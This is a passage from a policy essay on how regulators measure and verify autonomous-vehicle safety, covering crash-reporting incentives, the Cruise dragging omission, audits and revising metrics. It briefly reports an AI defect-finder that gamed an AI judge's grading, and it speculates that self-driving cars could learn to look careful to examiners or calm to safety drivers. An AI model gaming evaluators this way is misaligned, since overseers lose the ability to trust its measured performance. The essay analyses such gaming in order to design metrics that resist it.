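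They also noticed that a measure can drift past its cap. Training stops rewarding the measure once it reaches the cap, but improving other measures can still raise it. Some of their versions therefore push each measure back to its target if it goes too high.

More measures help less if they share the same errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites studies in which combining several learned reward models reduced the problem but correlated errors persisted. If k measures are equally noisy and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

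(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

times that of a single measure. Five measures with independent errors cut the variance to 20 percent, but with a correlation of 0.5 it only falls to 60 percent, and no number of further measures can bring it below 50. Near misses, hard braking and following distance might look like three measures of safety. If all three come from the car's own sensors and the car fails to detect a cyclist, none of them will register the danger. An insurance claim or a witness's call to 911 would be a more useful addition.

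Each extra limit also gives a good system another chance to fail by accident. If a system that deserves to pass has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. A drafter should therefore prefer a few measures from different sources to a long list from a single source.

### Arguments in place of numbers

A regulator can also ask a company to explain why its system is safe. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of the 2026 rules that covers commercial service, requires a company to describe its safety case and the evidence behind it. The safety case must cover faulty equipment, dangerous behaviour by equipment that works as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations, in line with relevant standards and best practices. A company that leaves out a required element must justify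 the omission.

California also uses numbers, but those numbers alone could not show that a car is safe. Most companies must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads across the conditions in which they want to operate. At the rate of human drivers in the IIHS study, about four crashes per million miles, a car would average 0.2 crashes over that distance. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a better than even chance of finishing without a crash. The application also includes the past year's crash reports, but there is no pass mark for them, so officials have to weigh them as part of the argument.

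A company arguing that its car stops for school buses might claim that the car recognizes a bus's signals in all permitted conditions, that it stops in time after recognizing them, and that remote staff can't wrongly tell it to go on. Each claim needs its own evidence. An assessor can then ask what happens when a lorry hides the signals or a bus has broken lights. A score of 99 percent on a fixed set of scenes would not show how the car handles those cases. Such an argument also contains no formula that an algorithm could simply maximize.

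But a company can still make its argument more persuasive without making the car safer. It writes the document, chooses the evidence and learns from each round of questions what the assessor likes to read. AI makes this easier, since a company can generate many drafts and keep the most persuasive. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an example in which an AI system looked for defects and an AI judge graded its explanations. A change to the system's instructions made it adopt vocabulary that the judge graded highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. Human assessors may be harder to sway, but nobody seems to have tested them in this way on safety cases.

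When Britain's Department for Transport asked in 2025 how to judge self-driving vehicles, it received 80 responses. Some respondents objected that the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, without enough independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with driving tests for people and the regulation of medicines. California's department is allowed, but not required, to consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. It would help if the department paid one of those experts to argue against release and made the company state in advance what evidence from the road would prove its argument wrong.

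### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a qualitative standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles, including that vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and interact safely with emergency services. Several of the ten cover conduct that crash rates don't measure, such as blocking an ambulance.

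The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the condition for release, but it could still be used as a check afterwards. The Act requires the government to assess the fleet's safety every year, and better data will be available for those assessments.

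The phrase sets a higher standard than average driving, and British law already uses it to judge whether a person is driving safely. Courts apply it to what one driver did on one occasion, but an official who authorizes a vehicle has to predict what thousands of copies will do in situations that have not happened yet.

The main complaint about the standard is that it is vague. In *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, a study for the department, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note that earlier research and consultation had found no clear definition of it. Participants in the study's workshops also often found the phrase ambiguous, although they could readily describe how a careful driver behaves. Two assessors could therefore reach different decisions about the same car, and a company that loses has grounds to dispute the decision. The American court that rejected the test dummy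 with the variable neck in 1972 would probably have objected to this standard even more strongly.

Officials are making the standard more concrete. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This will make decisions more consistent and easier to defend, but it also gives developers something to optimize again. If examiners rate enough drives, a developer can train a model to predict their ratings and then train the car on the predictions. The car might learn to look careful to an examiner, much as a car trained on takeovers might learn to look calm to its safety driver. To check for this, the agencies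 could have different examiners watch the car in places where the developer did not expect a test.

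## Checking the reports and revising the metric

An examiner can watch a car during a test, but regulators learn what happens on the road mainly from the company that runs the cars. That company decides which events fit the definition and writes the reports the regulator uses to judge it. Even a well-defined metric fails if the company counts events inaccurately or dishonestly. It can also fail after years of honest reporting if companies adapt to it and nobody revises it.

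### When honest reporting pays

A company that cares only about money will report honestly if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that someone discovers a false or missing report, F is what the company then loses, and G is what it gains by misreporting.

A company can gain much more by hiding a serious crash than by hiding a minor one. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of staff time and costs $252.58, so a company that skips a report on a dented bumper saves about that much. Hiding a crash bad enough that officials might suspend the whole service could be worth millions.

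The maximum fine under the federal crash-reporting order is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139.4 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA. The maximum fine for one missing report would be about $10.2 million after a year and would take almost 14 years to reach the cap. The table shows how likely discovery must be for honest reporting to be the cheaper choice. Its first column of fines uses the $2.1 million that Cruise paid in total for an incomplete account of one crash.

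| Gain from misreporting | Fines of $2.1 million | Fine of $10.2 million | Fine of $139.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $253 (cost of one report) | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| $1 million | 47% | 10% | 0.7% |
| $20 million | Fines are too low | Fine is too low | 14% |

Fines easily exceed what a company saves on paperwork, but they do little to stop it from hiding a serious crash unless it expects a fine near the cap. F also includes the loss of permits or customers, which may cost the company far more than the fine.

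A regulator can often raise p more easily than F. The chance of discovery also grows as a company hides more. If each hidden crash has an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered, a company that hides 20 has a 64 percent chance of having at least one discovered.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise promptly told NHTSA about its driverless car's crash on October 2, 2023, but left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The car had failed to detect that she was underneath it and tried to pull over, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

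The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover what happened after the impact but also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its next report, ten days after the crash, still left out the dragging. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise did not mention the dragging in a report until its third, a month after the crash, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*.

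SFist (2024) reported that NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested. State officials waited longer. On October 3, Cruise did not tell the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses robotaxi services, that the car had driven on with the pedestrian beneath it, according to a CPUC staff declaration (2023). Another CPUC declaration records that the commission asked for video on October 5 and received it on October 19.

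NHTSA's civil penalty was $1.5 million, according to Chapman (2024), *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. The state penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked why it should not pay more. Together, the three fines probably cost Cruise much less than the suspension of its California permits on October 24, 2023, which The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* attributes to Cruise's failure to cooperate with the investigation.

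Cruise's crash count was correct throughout because the company had reported the crash. An auditor who compared the count with police records would have found nothing wrong, although the report left out the car's worst mistake. To catch the omission, officials needed to watch the video, which NHTSA received the same day Cruise filed the false report. Regulators should therefore check a sample of written accounts against recordings, starting with crashes that injured someone.

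### Crashes that a company never hears about

Fines do not deter an omission that the rule permits. The federal order requires a company to report a crash only after the company has notice of it, and does not require the company to seek further details. NHTSA warns that a company with advanced remote data may report more crashes because it learns of more. A company can therefore lower its count by collecting less data.

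The consumer organization Consumer Reports considers under-reporting the program's main weakness. Its *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) accused many companies of "drastically" underreporting crashes, but did not estimate how many were missing. Consumer Reports (2026) cited a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit information on crashes. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators called.

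Consumer Reports proposes that any company able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance should be required to find and report crashes. Companies would then no longer benefit from not looking for crashes. But a company could still build cars that transmit less data, so the rule would also have to set the minimum data every car must send after a crash.

Tesla files about 85 percent of all reports on driver-assistance crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert believes that Tesla's systems also cover more miles than any competitor's, so the share alone does not show that they are more dangerous. But Tesla keeps the crash description confidential in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert's publication has begun to identify the fatal crashes by matching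 the remaining fields, such as city, vehicle and time, with local news.

Tesla has also reported crashes late. NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025 because it had received reports "several months or more" after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Late reports delay the discovery of defects whether or not the delay is deliberate.

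### NHTSA's reasons against independent verification

Several organizations asked NHTSA in 2026 to have someone verify the reports. NHTSA declined in May because verification would delay the reports and add to companies' burden. It wants reports while the evidence is fresh, which is why companies must report even unconfirmed allegations. NHTSA added that the reports are only one of its sources, that it investigates further where appropriate, and that it already compares what companies file with police reports, news and complaints. Some proposals, such as tamper-proof digital ledgers in cars, went beyond what a reporting order can require.

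These are good reasons not to verify a report before the company files it, but checking a random sample afterwards wouldn't delay any filings. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year. If each check took ten hours, checking one in 20 would take about 4,800 hours, a quarter of the time NHTSA expects companies to spend on filing.

Half of that effort should start from outside records, because auditors can't find missing reports by checking only the submitted ones. An auditor could sample police reports and insurance claims that involve a company's cars, then look for the matching crash reports. As with randomly drawn test cases, 59 records would usually be enough to catch a company that had left out 5 percent of its crashes.

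### Response times in San Francisco

Some performance requirements come with no reports. Under California law, emergency dispatchers and crews must be able to reach a robotaxi company's remote staff within 30 seconds. The DMV's draft rules of December 2025 relied on companies to certify that they could meet this limit. In SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency asked for monthly reports showing how many calls companies connected within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or longer.

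This is better than requesting a single pass rate, because a company that answers 95 percent of calls in time might answer the rest after 40 seconds or after ten minutes. The agency also specified that the person who answers must understand the vehicle's situation and be able to influence its movement. Otherwise a company could meet the limit with a receptionist or a chatbot. Dispatchers have their own call records, so the city could check the company's figures for those calls with little effort.

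The agency raised a related problem with cars that staff have to come and move. San Francisco's crews have waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to arrive, and the draft set no limit on that delay. If only the 30-second call counts, a company will have a reason to spend money on its call centre but not on recovery crews, so the city also wanted a standard for response on the street. It suggested using emergency agencies' information to check companies' reports of immobilized cars, since companies may be poor judges of whether their cars got in the way.

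### Four independent records

Each outside record misses something, so a regulator has to choose one that does not share the weakness it is trying to detect.

| Record | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | An officer may have seen the scene | Drivers never report about half of all crashes |
| Insurance claims | The other driver has a reason to file | Claims arrive late and depend on coverage |
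| Vehicle recorders | They preserve speed and braking before impact | Someone has to retrieve and interpret the data |
| Public complaints | They include dangerous behaviour without a crash | Publicity affects how many people complain |

Complaints proved useful when NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints, one news report and six mandated crash reports about cars that allegedly mishandled red lights. Drivers can complain about a car that ran a red light and hit nothing, so the extra 12 complaints do not show that Tesla hid 12 crashes. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Maryland, where NHTSA's work with the state police suggested that the fault was repeatable.

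Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from complaints, but officials can use a single complaint to decide what to investigate. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes, so officials would not have learned of the alleged speeding from a crash metric.

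Event data recorders provide narrower evidence, of what the car did just before impact. A December 2024 rule lengthened the recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposes amendments in response to petitions. Even the longer recording would not cover the federal order's 30-second window, so officials would still need the company's own logs.

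Comparing two sets of crash records gives an estimate of how many crashes are missing from both. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes in a city, and the police have records of 50 crashes of its cars that meet the same definition. If 40 appear in both, the company reported 80 percent of the crashes the police knew about. If it also reported 80 percent of the crashes the police didn't know about, there were 100 crashes in total. The company would have left out 20, including ten that the police didn't record either.

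That estimate probably favors the company, because a serious crash is more likely than a minor one to appear in both records. Calculating it separately for each level of severity reduces the error. Outsiders will struggle to make any such estimate from the federal data, because the public files give only the month of each crash. NHTSA has the full dates and could calculate and publish the estimate.

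### How fast the rules change

Even accurate reports lose value if companies adapt to the definition faster than officials can revise it. NHTSA has revised the federal order three times:

| Version | Date | Time since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Issued June 29, 2021 | – |
| First amendment | In effect August 12, 2021 | 6 weeks |
| Second amendment | In effect May 15, 2023 | 21 months |
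| Third amendment | In effect June 16, 2025 | 25 months |

The first amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 did not change the requirements in substance, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The agency issued the second in 2023 (*Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*) and has since gone about two years between revisions.

Companies can change their software much faster. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update about a month after the dragging, according to Newsday. If a company retrained its driving system every month, it would have produced about 25 versions between the second and third amendments. Not every update retrains the system, and most aren't meant to improve a reported number. But each new version is another chance to lower the count, even by accident, without making the car safer.

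The order may soon become harder to change. NHTSA planned to propose a permanent regulation in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and was still planning one in May 2026. A regulation would protect the reporting from a sudden repeal and give the public a say in its content, but officials would need longer to fix a bad definition. NHTSA could compromise by putting the duty to report, the penalties and the power to audit in the regulation, and leaving thresholds and form fields to an order that it can revise on a fixed schedule.

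### The cost of changing a definition

A regulator that changes its metric too often can't tell whether anything has improved. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because a different window would make trends harder to compare. The industry had asked for five seconds, to match an international rule on driver assistance. The shorter window would make it much easier to keep a crash out of the count by handing control back to the driver shortly beforehand, since a car at 30 mph covers only 220 feet in five seconds.

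NHTSA could avoid much of this conflict by recording a time instead of a yes or no. If each report gave the number of seconds between the system's last use and the impact, anyone could count crashes using a window of 5, 10 or 30 seconds. Similarly, reports that give the estimated repair cost let regulators later raise the $1,000 limit and recalculate old figures. Lowering the limit would not work, because not all crashes below the old limit were reported.

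The 2025 amendment narrowed the reporting requirement, so companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. If the number of reports fell after June 2025, the rule change could account for some of the fall.

When a definition has to change, the agency can collect data under both definitions for a year. Suppose 200 crashes meet the old definition and 140 of them meet the new one. The agency can then multiply earlier totals by 0.7 to compare them with later ones. That 70 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points. For a company with 20 crashes, the margin is about 20 points, so a separate correction for each small company would be mostly noise.

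The overlap can also show which companies the change favours. If the new version still counts 90 percent of one company's crashes but only half of another's, officials should find out why before they adopt it. Only one version should carry consequences during that year, or companies will have to satisfy both.

### Signs that a metric has stopped working

Reviews need evidence that the metric itself cannot provide. The following signals would give a regulator reason to investigate:

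| Signal | Data needed | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes fall but insurance claims do not | Claims against the same fleet in the same period | The reporting rule changed |
| Results cluster just inside a limit | The measured value of each event, including a sample of uncounted ones | Companies made real but small improvements |
| Activity moves to exempt categories | Miles and events in those categories too | The company entered a new market |
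| Companies hear of more crashes from outsiders, or report them later | The date and source of notice | A data system failed |

The regulator can check for the first signal without knowing the mileage. Suppose a fleet has 100 reported crashes and 80 insurance claims against it in one year, then 60 reports and 76 claims in the next. Safer cars or less driving should reduce both numbers by a similar proportion, but reports per claim fell from 1.25 to 0.79, more than chance would usually explain. The comparison works only if the claims cover the same kinds of crashes as the reports, so the regulator should exclude claims for damage too slight to report.

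An official needs the individual values to look for clusters like the hiring ratios just above 0.8. For California's hard-braking count, the official would have to ask companies for a random sample of all braking, including stops at 4.9 m/s², which they do not report.

Exemptions can make a metric nearly irrelevant even if companies don't change their behaviour. SFMTA objected that the braking count covers only roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph, although San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving has taken place, has hardly any such roads. Labels also affect what companies must report, because automated driving systems and driver assistance have different reporting thresholds. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes classified one as the other. A regulator should therefore track how many vehicles change labels and whether their technology changed at the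 time.

NHTSA could start using the last signal in the table immediately, because its form already has a field for the source of each notice. If a company used to learn of crashes from its own cars and now learns of them mostly from lawyers and journalists, it has probably lost data or stopped looking for crashes.

None of these signals should lead to an automatic penalty. If a regulator checks four signals for each of 20 companies, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the regulator will get about four false alarms a year.

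### Reviews and the power to ask

After an alarm, the regulator must be able to demand more information than the routine form provides. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), for example, NHTSA listed more than 120 late crash reports from Tesla and asked, for each one, when Tesla first had notice of the crash and what its employees did to discover it. NHTSA also asked for a history of outages in Tesla's reporting systems and a list of customers' claims that might describe unreported crashes. Tesla faced daily fines if it failed to answer fully. A request like this takes much more work per company than a routine form, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where a signal or a random audit has pointed to a problem.

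Without a review date, an agency has to find time to reopen a rule that nobody is complaining about. Each issue of the federal order already expires after three years, and a separate paperwork law requires NHTSA to seek approval and invite comments. In the 2026 round, however, NHTSA received 14 comments and left the order unchanged. It could weigh arguments about under-reporting, but no published audit showed how many crashes were missing.

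A more useful review would begin a year after the metric takes effect, once companies have had time to adapt. Before the review, the agency would publish the results of its audits and signals, and the change it would consider for each problem. It could then make ordinary revisions on the same date every year and keep an emergency procedure for loopholes that endanger people.

### What the industry objects to

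The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the American market, argues that NHTSA underestimates the burden of reporting crashes. The agency's estimate of about 19,200 hours and $2.4 million a year covers only the reports it receives, but companies also have to review crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under an older federal programme, they submitted about 18,000 claims and notices of crashes a year, and a growing share of cars has driver assistance.

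The objection is fair, but the cost would still be small for the industry as a whole. If each of 18,000 cases took a company ten hours, the total at NHTSA's labour rate, including the reports, would be about $25 million a year, or $1.60 for each of the 15.7 million model year 2025 vehicles sold in the United States. The work would be harder for a small developer than for a large carmaker. Regulators could help by accepting one report for federal, state and local use. San Francisco could still compare that report with its own emergency records, which a purely national system might never use.

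The alliance also objects that nobody has weighed the burden of reporting against a safety benefit, and that crash data without mileage is of limited use. NHTSA answers that driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations, but it has not estimated how many injuries they prevented. The objection about mileage supports the mileage reports that IIHS had asked for. It does not support the alliance's proposal to drop driver-assistance reports altogether, because the complaints and claims that remained would lack mileage too.

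Uncertainty is the harder objection, because carmakers design vehicles years ahead and early accounts of a crash are often ambiguous. Companies could plan if the agency revised the metric on a set date each year and published the new definition at least a year in advance. The agency can also waive penalties for honest early mistakes that a company corrects promptly, but it should withdraw that protection once the company knows its report is wrong. Under this rule, Cruise could have corrected its first report within days without a penalty, but would have risked one by waiting a month.
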